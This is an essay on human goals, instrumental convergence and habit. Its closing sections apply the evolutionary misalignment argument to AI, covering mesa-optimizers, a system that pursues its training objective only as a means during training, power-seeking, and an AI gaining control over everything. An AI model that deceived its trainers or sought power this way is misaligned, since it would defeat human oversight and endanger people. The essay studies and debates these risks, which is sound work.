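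The anthropologist Hector Qirko proposed an explanation closer to the executor view. Monasteries and convents often separate recruits from their families, dress them alike and have them call one another "brother" and "sister". Like a shared childhood in a kibbutz, these practices may act as old cues to kinship. Religious orders may therefore direct toward strangers an evolved readiness to make sacrifices for relatives. Religious life could also attract people because many communities admire those who enter it.

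These drives may well explain why some people join an order and find it bearable. But a monk has to learn from a tradition when to fast and why to pray for the dead, just as a mathematician has to learn what counts as a proof. Unlike the mathematician's goal, the monk's vow of celibacy directly opposes one of his strongest evolved drives. The drive remains, and some monks break the vow or leave to marry. Those who keep it may be relying on other evolved desires to resist this one.

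A long-term goal can also outlast the drive that led someone to adopt it. Suppose a nun joined her order for the companionship, and the other sisters died until she lived alone. If she moved to a parish where she could have friends but no longer keep her vows, companionship was probably still her main aim. If she stayed and kept the hours of prayer with nobody there to notice, she had come to value her vocation for its own sake.

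## Why people with different aims seek money, power and knowledge

A nun, a surgeon and a mathematician want very different lives, but all of them can use money, education and some say in the decisions that affect them. Even a monastery whose monks own nothing needs a building, a leader and people who can read. Philosophers distinguish final goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which a person wants because they help reach other goals. When people, or agents of any kind, have different final goals but share instrumental ones, philosophers call it instrumental convergence.

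Omohundro and Bostrom first stated the idea for AI. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would show certain universal drives, so even a system with a harmless goal could behave harmfully. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro and argued more generally that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same things, because these raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources, and later writers added power.

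### Counting the goals that a resource serves

Suppose a woman of 30 has no savings, holds no office and left school at 16. The table lists seven final goals she might have and shows whether money, power and knowledge would each make that goal achievable or clearly improve her chances. The entries are rough guesses.

| Final goal | $200,000 in savings | A science degree | Election as mayor |
|---|---|---|---|
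| Open a restaurant | Yes | No | No |
| Sail around the world | Yes | No | No |
| Become a surgeon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prove a famous theorem | Yes | Yes | No |
| Save a local forest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bring a railway station to the town | No | No | Yes |
| Live in poverty as a nun | No | No | No |
| Goals helped | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Savings help with five of the seven goals because people accept money in exchange for many things, including time. The would-be mathematician could use savings to stop working for a few years. A mayor's authority is more limited because it covers only what a mayor may decide. If the woman expected her goals to change by age 40 but had no idea which of the seven she would have, saving would be her best preparation.

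A different list of goals would give different totals, and the table leaves out the time and effort needed to get each resource. If she wants to sail around the world and would need fifteen years to save $200,000, she may do better to join a crew next month.

### Reasoning and reward

People may seek money, power and knowledge because they have worked out that these are useful. On this explanation, a woman saving to open a restaurant values her savings much as she values a bus ticket, for what it lets her do. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Nearly everyone in a modern society has reason to file one, since it avoids trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to file taxes.

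Alternatively, people may find these things rewarding in themselves. Selection could have produced this, since men with more wealth or political influence tended to have more children in nonindustrial societies. Coins are less than three thousand years old, too recent for selection to have built a complex mechanism for wanting them, but a desire for resources or respect could easily extend to money. People can also come to want a thing for itself during their own lifetime, a process Allport called functional autonomy. A man who grew up poor may save because he fears hunger, and at 80, with more than he can ever spend, still feel a small pleasure whenever his balance rises.

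If selection made resources rewarding because they aided reproduction, people with different aims would now want them because they share ancestors. This would not be convergence, in which each aim gives people its own reason to seek the same resources. Similarly, a surgeon and a nun both like sugar because they inherited the taste, not because sugar helps with their work.

Bostrom explains human accumulation largely by social motives that people share. He notes that people usually seek far more resources than their biological needs require, partly for comfort but largely to gain status, mates, friends and influence. He thinks people less often accumulate wealth for altruistic purposes or for expensive projects unrelated to their social position.

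The explanations lead to different predictions. Someone who wants money, power or knowledge only as a means should lose interest when they have enough for their purpose or when it stops helping, while someone who wants it for itself should carry on.

### Lottery winners

If people work only for what money buys, a windfall should lead them to work less. A person who loves earning or accumulating money has less reason to cut back. Lotteries offer a good test because chance determines which players win and how much.

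*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) studied a large sample of Swedish lottery players. Winners' earnings fell modestly right after the win and stayed lower. The reduction was similar across sexes, ages and levels of education. A model based on these results implies that for every 100 kronor won, a winner aged 20 would earn 17 kronor less over the rest of their life, and a winner aged 60 would earn 4 kronor less, presumably because they have fewer working years left.

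American lottery winners reduced their earnings more. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) found in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* that for each extra dollar of unearned income in a given period, a household earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less in taxes on its earnings and spent 60 cents more. The response varied with how much people earned.

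The Swedish figures cover a lifetime and the American ones a single period, but we can roughly convert between them. Suppose a 40-year-old American wins $400,000, spends it evenly over 40 years and retires at 65. She has an extra $10,000 a year and earns $5,000 a year less for 25 years. Her lost earnings total $125,000, or about 31 cents per dollar of the prize, still well above the Swedish range of 4 to 17 cents.

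Both results count against the idea that people in general work for money with an appetite that no amount of it affects. They don't show that money is only a means, because that view is compatible with a reduction of almost any size. Suppose a worker could earn *M* by working every available hour, and also has unearned income *y*. She uses a fixed share *s* of the total for goods and takes the rest as free time. Ignoring taxes, she spends *s*(*M* + *y*), so she has to earn

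*s*(*M* + *y*) − *y* = *sM* − (1 − *s*)*y*.

If a person devotes a share *s* of her resources to goods and the rest to free time, each extra dollar of unearned income lowers her earnings by 1 − *s* dollars. If she divides her resources equally, she earns 50 cents less. If she cares mostly about goods and *s* is 0.9, she earns only 10 cents less, even though she still wants money only for what it buys. A miser who enjoys each new dollar less than the last would also work less after a windfall, so a drop in earnings does not rule out that some winners want money for its own sake.

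People also get things from a job that a prize cannot replace, such as respect, company and the chance to use a skill. A carpenter who wins a million dollars and keeps making chairs may not care about money at all. A researcher could test this by offering to let him continue without pay.

### Power over others and freedom from them

Someone may want a higher position to direct other people, or to stop other people from directing them. A clerk who dreams of running the office may mostly want to choose his own hours. If so, he should lose interest in promotion once he can choose them some other way, such as by working for himself.

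In nine studies reported in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (2016), Joris Lammers and colleagues found that people wanted power to gain autonomy, meaning freedom from the influence of others, rather than to gain influence over others. Gaining autonomy satisfied their desire for power, but gaining influence did not.

This suggests that many people's desire for power can be satisfied without anyone else having to obey them. That fits instrumental convergence fairly well, since freedom from interference is useful to a sailor, a mathematician and a nun alike. But Deci and Ryan count autonomy among the basic psychological needs, which would make it an end in itself. The studies separate the desire for autonomy from the desire for control over others, but leave open whether people want autonomy for its own sake or for what they can do with it. Autonomy also wouldn't be enough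 for everyone. A woman who wants a railway station for her town needs influence over budgets as well as control over her own life.

The distinction also affects how much one person's pursuit of power threatens others. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and points out that people need not compete for it. In his example, friends ordering a pizza all like the same toppings and are so meek that they would accept any other suggestion, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Once people want different things and refuse to give way, one person's power begins to limit another's. This happens when clerks all want to run the same office, but not when each wants control only over their own hours.

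### Knowledge that changes no decision

Information is useful in a precise sense when it could change what someone does. Suppose a woman has to choose between two jobs. She would rate the safe one 6 out of 10. The other would turn out to be either a 10 or a 0, with equal chances, so its average is 5 and she should take the safe one. If she could first find out how the risky job would turn out, she would take it when it was a 10 and otherwise fall back on the safe one, for an average of

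½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8.

The information is worth 8 − 6 = 2 to her. Free information of this kind never makes a rational chooser worse off on average, because she can ignore it. If finding out required a year's unpaid trial that she rated as a loss of 3, she should choose without it. If the risky job could only turn out to be a 5 or a 0, the information would be worth nothing, since she would take the safe job either way.

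Bostrom uses this kind of reasoning to explain why people often forgo knowledge. Much of it is irrelevant to their goals, learning takes time, and they can ask an expert. Some people prefer not to know certain things, such as how a film ends. Sometimes other people's reactions also make ignorance useful. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

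People do not seek knowledge only because it is useful. An accountant who spends her weekends reading about dinosaurs will never make a decision that depends on the length of a diplodocus. Selection may have favored curiosity because nobody can tell in advance which facts will matter. Usefulness would then explain why people are curious, but the accountant need not have it in mind when she reads.

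### Why most people stop short

Although money and power help with many goals, few people try to get as much of either as they can. In surveys, most people named a limited sum as enough for their ideal life. Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that resources would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Gallow separates the two in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow might find a billion dollars useful but is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would probably fail and would take time that Gallow values more than the wealth.

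The risk of loss can be enough to stop someone. Suppose a civil servant rates her present life at 60, life as a minister at 70, and life after a public disgrace at 0. If *p* is the chance that seeking the ministry ends in disgrace, and she becomes minister otherwise, she should try only if

70(1 − *p*) > 60,

which means that *p* must be less than one in seven. If the ministry would raise her rating only to 65, she should accept a risk of no more than one in thirteen. If it would cost her every evening with her children, she might rate it at 55, and then she should turn it down even if she were certain to get it.

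Having more options can itself be a disadvantage. Gallow notes that choosing among more options takes longer, and that people may resent someone who has more choices than they do or gang up on someone who tries to dominate them. Whether a resource is useful also depends on a person's position. Mechanical looms made cloth production more efficient, but Bostrom points out that the English handloom weavers who opposed them may have had good reasons, since the looms threatened to make their skill worthless.

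People's other final goals also limit how far they pursue money and power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that he hopes to receive his pay every month, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He has plenty of uses for the money, but he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that most people pursue some money and power, that far fewer pursue a great deal when doing so seriously harms others, and that hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control of the world. He thinks this is partly because they would expect to fail and partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

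People may hold back from seeking unlimited power because they dislike the idea of ruling the world or because they expect to fail. In the first case their restraint reflects their values and would survive a good opportunity, but in the second it might not. It is hard to tell from everyday behavior which reason applies, because almost nobody has had a realistic chance of unlimited power. Petty theft is a better test, since many people have chances to steal at little risk and don't take most of them.

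### Goals drawn at random

Some philosophers have asked what an agent would do if its final goals were drawn at random from all possible goals, to find out how much follows from usefulness alone. Any tendency such an agent showed would not come from human nature. Gallow first considers a single choice between two acts with different consequences, and proves that randomly drawn desires are exactly as likely to favor one act as the other. This result has little bearing on money or power, which are useful for later choices, so the results for sequences of choices are more relevant.

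Suppose an agent sees five prizes in turn and can take each one when it appears or wait for the next. An agent that looks ahead will take the first prize only if it likes that one best. If its desires are random, the first prize will be its favorite one time in five, so it will wait four times out of five. Gallow concludes that such agents favor choices that leave more choices for later. But this bias is not the same as wanting to survive or gather resources. If an agent could either stop safely or play Russian roulette, and surviving each round brought another choice, the bias would favor playing.

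Tarsney defended a limited version of the thesis in reply to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers all the same prospects and some extra ones. Having more money comes close to being such a position, because it can improve a person's chances of success at whatever they try. However, most real choices add some prospects and remove others, and then there may be no fact about which position gives more power.

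An example based on one of Tarsney's proofs shows the difficulty. Suppose a school assigns departing students to ten trades by lottery, with equal chances, but lets one girl change her odds in one of two ways. She can remove one trade, which leaves nine with equal chances, or she can triple the weight of one trade, which gives it a 3 in 12 chance and each of the others a 1 in 12 chance.

| What would make her happy | Chance of happiness if she strikes out a trade | Chance of happiness if she triples one |
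|---|---|---|
| Any trade except mining | 1 | 11/12 |
| Only music | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Which privilege is more useful depends on what each girl wants. The girl who dreads mining should choose the veto, and the girl who cares most about music should choose the extra weight. People face similar choices between a secure pension and the capital to start a business.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would let them bring about almost any outcome they liked. In a world like ours, it may predict rather little, because even the most powerful people have no such chance, and seeking power is risky and usually means giving up a quiet private life. By the same reasoning, the fact that most people do not seek great power is only weak evidence against the thesis as applied to agents in a much stronger position.

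People also don't fit the part of the thesis that Gallow finds most plausible, that agents tend to preserve their own goals. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change its desires so that it will certainly choose *a*. Two of the three possible results require keeping its desires. If each result is equally likely to be the one it likes best, the agent has a two in three chance of keeping its desires. Neither Gallow nor Tarsney finds an equally general reason to gather resources without further assumptions about the agent's situation.

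People work hard for resources but, as Bostrom observes, often seem happy to let their final goals drift. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake once it is born. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience and social role of a parent. People do guard some goals, and few parents would take a pill that made them stop loving their child. But if people sought money and power mainly because these serve any goal they might have, we would expect them to guard their goals at least as carefully as they pursue money and power. Shared evolved desires for resources and respect, together with what people learn to value, explain the difference better.

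## How much of daily behavior is habit

People whose goals are decades away still spend much of each day doing what they did the day before. A habit is a learned link by which a situation triggers an action without deliberation. If most behavior is habit, long-range plans might have little effect on people's lives, as the word "executor" is sometimes taken to imply. A particular habit, such as taking the 8:15 train, is not inherited, so it is not an adaptation, though the ability to form habits presumably is.

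### How a setting comes to trigger an action

On her first morning in a new apartment, a student has to find the kettle and decide whether she wants coffee. She enjoys the coffee and makes it again the next day in the same kitchen. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, explain that each rewarded repetition slightly strengthens a link in memory between the action and its setting, which includes the place, the time of day and whatever the person did just before. Eventually, walking into the kitchen brings making coffee to mind, and she tends to do it unless she has a reason to stop and the chance to think of it.

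A habit can serve a goal that the person isn't thinking about. Fastening a seatbelt makes drivers safer, but those who do it every day need not think about safety each time. In *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, Rebar writes that several studies suggest an action repeated once a day takes about two months to become a habit, though one study found a range of 4 to 335 days.

### Whether an action persists when its outcome loses value

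Someone who walks to the bakery every morning may have a habit, or may simply want bread every morning. To tell the difference, researchers make the outcome less valuable and see whether the action stops. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe the standard test in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then let them eat pellets until they are full, or make them feel sick after eating some, and return them to a lever that no longer delivers anything, so they can't learn anything new during the test. Rats with moderate training press less than before, which shows that they were pressing to get the food. Rats with extensive training keep pressing, and researchers call this a habit. However, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many such studies actions did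 not become habitual even after extensive training.

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to find the same effect in people. Participants trained for either one day or three, pressing keys to earn two snacks, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three kept pressing for it. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through longer training, twice with this task, and failed every time. Two later teams also failed to replicate the 2009 result.

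The two later teams noticed that most of their participants kept pressing after either amount of training, and suggested that one day had been enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran an experiment with money instead, in which pressing for one of the two outcomes began to cost participants money. Of 107 students, 71 cut back sharply on that outcome, and those with three days of training were if anything more likely to do so. The other 36 tended to rate the costly outcome as more pleasant, so some of them had probably misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalyzed the two snack experiments and found a similar pattern, though it was weak in one of them. Some participants who had seemed to act from habit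 were apparently still pursuing a goal that the researchers thought they had removed.

Habits show up more reliably when people have no time to think. In a 2019 experiment that Wood, Mazar and Neal describe, participants practiced pressing a particular key for each of several unfamiliar letters, and then learned that the correct keys had changed. They pressed the new keys when they had enough time, but went back to the old ones when they had to respond very quickly.

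Outside the laboratory, moviegoers who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate it even when it was stale and they said they disliked it. People with weaker popcorn habits ate less when it was stale. In a meeting room, everyone ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. Jan De Houwer suggested that regular moviegoers might value eating popcorn as part of the outing. Other psychologists argue that goals drive every action, so a professor who walks to a door he knows is closed must have a leftover goal of using it. Wood, Mazar and Neal object that no experiment could refute this, because its defenders can always propose another goal. They are right about the general claim, but researchers can still test for a particular hidden goal, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did with snacks.

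### How many daily actions are habits

Researchers can't run a devaluation test on everything a person does in a day, so they estimate how common habits are from what people report. For *Habits in Everyday Life* (2002), Wood, Quinn and Kashy gave students at Texas A&M University watches that chimed every hour. At each chime, students wrote down what they were doing and thinking. They also rated how often they had done it in the past month and whether they usually did it in the same place. An action counted as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and usually in the same location.

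By this definition, 35 percent of actions were habits in a study of 70 students, who spent a day recording one action each time a chime sounded. The figure was 43 percent in a study of 209 students, who spent two days recording everything they were doing at each chime. In the larger study, the share varied widely between activities.

| Activity | Share of entries that were habits |
|---|---|
| Washing, dressing and grooming | 88% |
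| Going to sleep and waking | 81% |
| Travel | 58% |
| Entertainment and news | 54% |
| Eating and drinking | 46% |
| Exercise | 44% |
| School work | 32% |
| Cleaning | 21% |

Repeating an action in one place does not prove that the setting triggers it. A student may attend a lecture in the same room every day and consider skipping it each time. But students' thoughts suggest that actions meeting the definition do tend to need less deliberate thought. In the larger study, students were thinking about something else during 51 percent of habits and 36 percent of other actions. The difference also appeared when Wood, Quinn and Kashy looked only at driving and watching television, so it did not arise just because habitual activities are easier.

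For *How habitual is everyday life?* (2025), Rebar, Vincent and colleagues sent prompts to the phones of 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week, asking how automatic their actions felt. They distinguished starting an action by habit from carrying it out by habit. For example, a woman may deliberate about whether to drive to a friend's house and then change gears without thinking. Participants started 65 percent of their actions by habit and carried out 88 percent by habit. Of all their actions, 76 percent matched their intentions.

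These percentages add up to 229 because they measure three different properties of the same actions. At least 53 percent of actions (65 + 88 − 100) must have been both triggered by habit and carried out habitually. The University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study* (2025) reports that 46 percent were both triggered by habit and intended, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

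| | In line with intentions | Not in line with intentions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started by habit | 46% | 19% | 65% |
| Not started by habit | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| Total | 76% | 24% | 100% |

People intended about 71 percent (46 / 65) of the actions they started by habit, so their intended actions were not limited to the 35 percent they started without habit. The university suggests that people form habits that support their goals. That may be true, but the 46 percent figure is not evidence for it, since about 49 percent of actions (0.65 × 0.76) would be both intended and started by habit if habit and intention were unrelated.

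Actions that people start and carry out by habit, against their intentions, are the most likely to show habit overriding a plan. *How much of our life is lived on autopilot?* (Young, 2025) puts these at one-sixth of the total. The true share could be higher, because an action can match a person's intentions without being part of any plan. Rebar describes the intention question as how much people had wanted to do what they were doing, and a man trying to lose weight may very much want the cake he is eating.

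The 2002 estimate of 43 percent and the newer estimate of 65 percent measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence that people have become more habitual. Wood, Quinn and Kashy counted repeated actions among students, while Rebar and colleagues asked a more varied group how automatic their actions felt. The newer figure also depends on how automatic an action must feel to count as habitual. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 3,755 reports from what appear to be the same 105 people Rebar and colleagues studied, who rated statements such as "I did without thinking" from 1 to 7. The average was 4.34, barely above the midpoint of 4, so many of the actions counted as habitual may have felt only somewhat automatic.

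### How people explain their habits

People may misjudge whether they are acting from habit. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, compared people's explanations of their behavior with what predicted it. College students who drank coffee said tiredness was about twice as important as habit in leading them to drink it. The students then recorded their coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week. Habit influenced their drinking as strongly as tiredness did, according to Miller (2022) in *Wake up and smell the habit*. Offering the students money for accurate explanations did not correct the mistake.

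The coffee study is correlational, but Mazar and Wood also ran an experiment with 809 adults. Participants recalled a happy, sad or neutral memory and then practiced pressing two keys, one of which later meant "yes" and the other "no". Some practiced the "no" key much more. They were more likely to refuse when the researchers asked everyone to help by doing extra trials, yet participants tended to attribute their answers to their mood. People might notice the influence of habit more easily in a decision that mattered more to them than doing a few extra trials.

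These results give reason to doubt what people say about their plans. A student who says she is studying because she wants to be a surgeon may be studying because she always sits down at her desk after dinner, and may have come up with the reason only when someone asked. The 76 percent of actions that people called intended may include many such cases. People may also have overlooked some of their habits, in which case the 65 percent figure is too low.

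A person can be wrong about why she did something on a particular evening and still be right about her long-term goal. A student's explanation of why she studied one evening is hard to check, but her claim that she has been trying to become a surgeon for six years is easier to check because she has chosen courses, paid application fees and turned down other offers. Those actions are better evidence of a plan than her explanation of any single evening.

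### What a count of moments leaves out

Both prevalence studies counted actions at sampled moments, which gives a minute spent brushing teeth the same weight as a minute spent choosing a career. This is a reasonable way to measure how people spend their time, but it does not measure how much their plans affect them, because a short decision can determine what someone does for years.

Suppose the woman who decides at 18 to become a surgeon spends 40 hours on the decision, reading about medical schools and talking to doctors. She then studies and trains for 40 hours a week, 45 weeks a year, until she is 33, for a total of 27,000 hours. If she starts her work by habit in 65 percent of those hours, a researcher would count 17,550 hours of habit, nearly all of which she would have spent differently if she had chosen law. She is awake for about 87,600 hours in those fifteen years. If she received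 42 prompts at random times over the whole period, as many as Rebar and colleagues sent each person, there would be about a 2 percent chance that one arrived while she was making the decision.

The table compares this decision with two smaller ones, using made-up figures.

| Decision | Time spent deciding | Later hours it affects |
|---|---|---|
| To become a surgeon | 40 hours | 27,000 |
| To study in the library on weekday evenings for a year | 30 minutes | 675 |
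| To brush her teeth tonight | None | 0.05 |

Routine may be necessary for a plan as long as becoming a surgeon, since a student who had to persuade herself every evening to study would often fail. In a study that Wood, Mazar and Neal describe, people tired themselves by using their weaker hand for everyday tasks. On those days they performed more of their habitual actions than usual, both helpful and unhelpful, but not more of their occasional ones. McLaurin and colleagues found that people acted slightly more habitually when they were sleepier than usual, although sleepiness explained only 2 percent of the variation. A student who always goes to the library after dinner may therefore still go there when she is too tired to think about surgery.

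The students who kept the 2002 diaries rated their habits as less important to their personal goals than their other actions, by 0.72 points on a five-point scale. This fits the idea that the actions that matter most to a plan are often less habitual. But the students may have underrated routines that their goals depended on, such as going to class.

High rates of habit are compatible with following a plan and with drifting into a career by chance. If a girl happens to sit next to a surgeon on a train and goes into medicine because he offers her a summer job, that meeting affects thousands of hours, just as a plan can. A large number of affected hours therefore does not prove that someone is following a plan.

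### Routines that outlast a plan

Routines can also continue after the plan behind them is gone. Suppose the woman became a surgeon to work in her home town, which had no surgeon. When she is 45, the town's hospital closes for good. She still gets up at half past five, drives to the city hospital where she has been gaining experience, and operates until evening. She may have found new reasons to do this, such as her salary or her colleagues. Or she may never have asked herself why she is still there, and a diary of her week would look much the same either way.

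A 2005 study of students who transferred to a new university suggests how to tell these possibilities apart. Wood, Mazar and Neal explain that students with strong exercise habits who could still exercise in the same kind of place, such as an indoor track, kept exercising whether or not they strongly intended to. Students with strong habits whose setting had changed kept exercising only if they had strong intentions. Watching television followed the same pattern.

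Studying that continues after a change of setting is stronger evidence of commitment than years of studying at the same desk, which may be partly habit. Medical training moves students from lecture halls to hospital wards, and often from one city to another. Each move removes many of the cues for their old routines, so a student who builds new study routines after every move is probably not acting from habit alone. Teachers and timetables also help her rebuild those routines, so studying in her free time is a better test of commitment than attending classes.

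### Measuring the effect of a plan

Researchers could better measure how much plans control behavior by tracking how much people's behavior changes when a major goal changes. They could recruit several hundred students who hope to become doctors and send them prompts for one week every three months over several years. Besides the usual questions about habit, the prompts would ask students where they were and what career they were aiming for. Some students would give up on medicine while living in the same place, and others would move but keep the goal.

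| What changes | If habit controls studying for medicine | If the plan controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | It continues for some time | It soon stops |
| Only the setting | It falls off | It resumes in the new place |
| Neither | It continues | It continues |

Most prompts in a single week arrive while people's goals and setting are stable, when habit and goal pursuit predict the same behavior.

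Researchers could also estimate how many waking hours depend on a long-range goal. Suppose that students who give up medicine spend 30 percent of their waking hours differently six months later, while similar students who keep the goal spend 10 percent differently. The goal would account for about 20 percent of waking hours, even if the students' behavior in those hours had felt automatic. The estimate would miss activities that serve both the old goal and the new one, such as earning money.

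Students may give up on becoming doctors for reasons that also affect how much they study. Someone who fails an important exam, for example, may lose both her goal and her confidence, and either loss could make her study less. Researchers could compare her with students who failed the same exam but still wanted to be doctors. Other students may stop studying first and only then decide that they never wanted to be doctors. Researchers could find out which came first by regularly prompting students to report their goals and how much they study. A student asked a year later might sincerely misremember the order.

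## The argument that humans are misaligned with natural selection

People are hardly ever trying to spread their genes, whether they are following a habit or a long-range plan. Natural selection favored inclusive fitness throughout human history, but it produced a species that mostly wants other things. Some writers on AI risk take this as a warning that companies that train an AI system to pursue one goal might end up with a system that pursues another.

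Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using a huge number of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose an objective, which is a rule for scoring the network's outputs, and run a procedure called gradient descent to set the weights. It calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would improve the score, changes all the weights a little in the better direction, and repeats this many times. The resulting network scores well, but developers usually can't tell from the weights how it does so.

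The argument from evolution has four steps:

1. Over many generations, natural selection favored whatever raised inclusive fitness.
2. It produced human brains, which can search for ways to reach a goal.
3. The goals that people pursue rarely include fitness.
4. Training also favors whatever scores well on an objective. If an AI system comes out of training with goals, that objective need not be among them.

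The claim that a system's goals need not match the objective is a weak one. Some versions of the argument add that the goals will probably differ from the objective, and that the difference will be disastrous. Most of the dispute is about these additions.

### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument its usual vocabulary. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly by an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

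A base optimizer is a process, such as gradient descent, that searches for a system that does well at some task. If that system is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer. Each optimizer has its own objective.

| Term | In AI training | In human evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | Gradient descent | Natural selection |
| Base objective, by which it selects among systems | The score that developers chose | Inclusive fitness, roughly |
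| Mesa-optimizer | A neural network that searches for good plans | A human brain |
| Mesa-objective, by which it selects among its own outputs | Whatever goal training happened to produce | Food, respect, company and so on |

Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out rules of thumb that selection favored, so they are not mesa-optimizers in this scheme. Humans also search for new ways to reach their goals, which is how they came to build computers. The same ability can lead them to do poorly on the base objective, as when a couple decides not to have children.

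Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to illustrate how training can produce the wrong goal. Developers reward an AI system for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. Two objectives then fit the training equally well:

*O*₁ = 1 if the system reaches a door, and 0 otherwise

*O*₂ = 1 if the system reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

The two give every training run the same score, so the scores cannot favor one over the other. The developers could then put the system in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If it goes to the doors, it has learned the intended goal. If it skillfully navigates to the red objects, its ability has carried over to the new mazes but the intended goal has not. Redness is a cue, as sweetness is for humans, and the new mazes create a mismatch.

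Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as an evocative comparison and, to some extent, an existence proof, meaning a single real case showing that something can happen. Their argument did not depend on it, and they wrote in a footnote that they did not expect the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny". They also described the danger that an AI system might understand the base objective and pursue it during training only as a means to some other goal. This danger has no clear parallel in human evolution because, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the 20th century.

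### From an analogy to a forecast

In 2022 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, both quoted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), drew a stronger conclusion from the human case. Soares expected that some AI system would eventually be able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them, much as humans reached the moon although selection had never favored good rocket engineers. He predicted that the system's good behavior would not carry over with its abilities, and called this the sharp left turn. Humans invented condoms, which prevent reproduction, and although they became able to work out how eating affects fitness, they did not start eating for that reason rather than from hunger, as apes do.

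Yudkowsky explained why abilities might carry over beyond training better than goals. False beliefs lead a system to make wrong predictions, which training can correct wherever they occur. But a system with the wrong goal may pass every test, as long as that goal leads to the same behavior during training as the right one.

The argument reached a much larger audience through Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarized the argument as saying that someone who knew only how selection had shaped humans would have found it very hard to predict that they would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them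 became a large one once they could make Oreos and Doritos.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's companion website, explains why selection might produce such goals. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a squirrel that hides nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring. It would need to understand winter, hunger and mating, but squirrels' ancestors had to survive many winters before any brain could understand these things. A simple urge to hide nuts was much easier for selection to produce. People likewise evolved a liking for sweetness instead of an understanding of nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that gradient descent also picks up whatever urges most easily improve the score, and that a very capable AI system would end up with a jumble of them. They expect human extinction to follow as a side effect of the system's strange goals.

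### Human numbers and individual choices

Humans may seem a strange example of misalignment with natural selection, given how many of them there are. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, estimated that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species by a measure such as the number of copies of their genes. If intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of extinct ones, but they have not. Cannell accepts that people rarely calculate their fitness, but thinks that only the result matters. He also points out that some people, such as nobles who cared about their bloodlines, do seem to aim at something like fitness. If other motives for having children failed, people like this would become more common.

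Commenters replied that selection does not favor large populations. It favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and such genes can make a population shrink. Suppose that each animal without a certain gene leaves

1.1 − 0.3*p*

offspring, where *p* is the share of animals that carry the gene, and that each carrier leaves 0.1 more. Before the gene appears, the population grows by 10 percent per generation. Carriers always do better than the others, so the gene spreads until every animal has it. Each then leaves 0.9 offspring, and the population shrinks by 10 percent per generation. Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and whole species, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

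One side of the debate points to the number of humans, which shows that their goals have served their genes well so far. The other points to low birth rates in rich countries, which show that most people there pass up many chances to spread their genes. Both can be true because pursuing a goal other than fitness can increase fitness for a long time and then stop doing so when conditions change.

The size of the human population also depends on the choices of billions of people, most of whom want at least some children. If one AI system gained control over everything, the outcome would depend on that system's goals instead of an average across many agents. Similarly, humanity's future would look very different if it depended on one randomly chosen person's desire for children.

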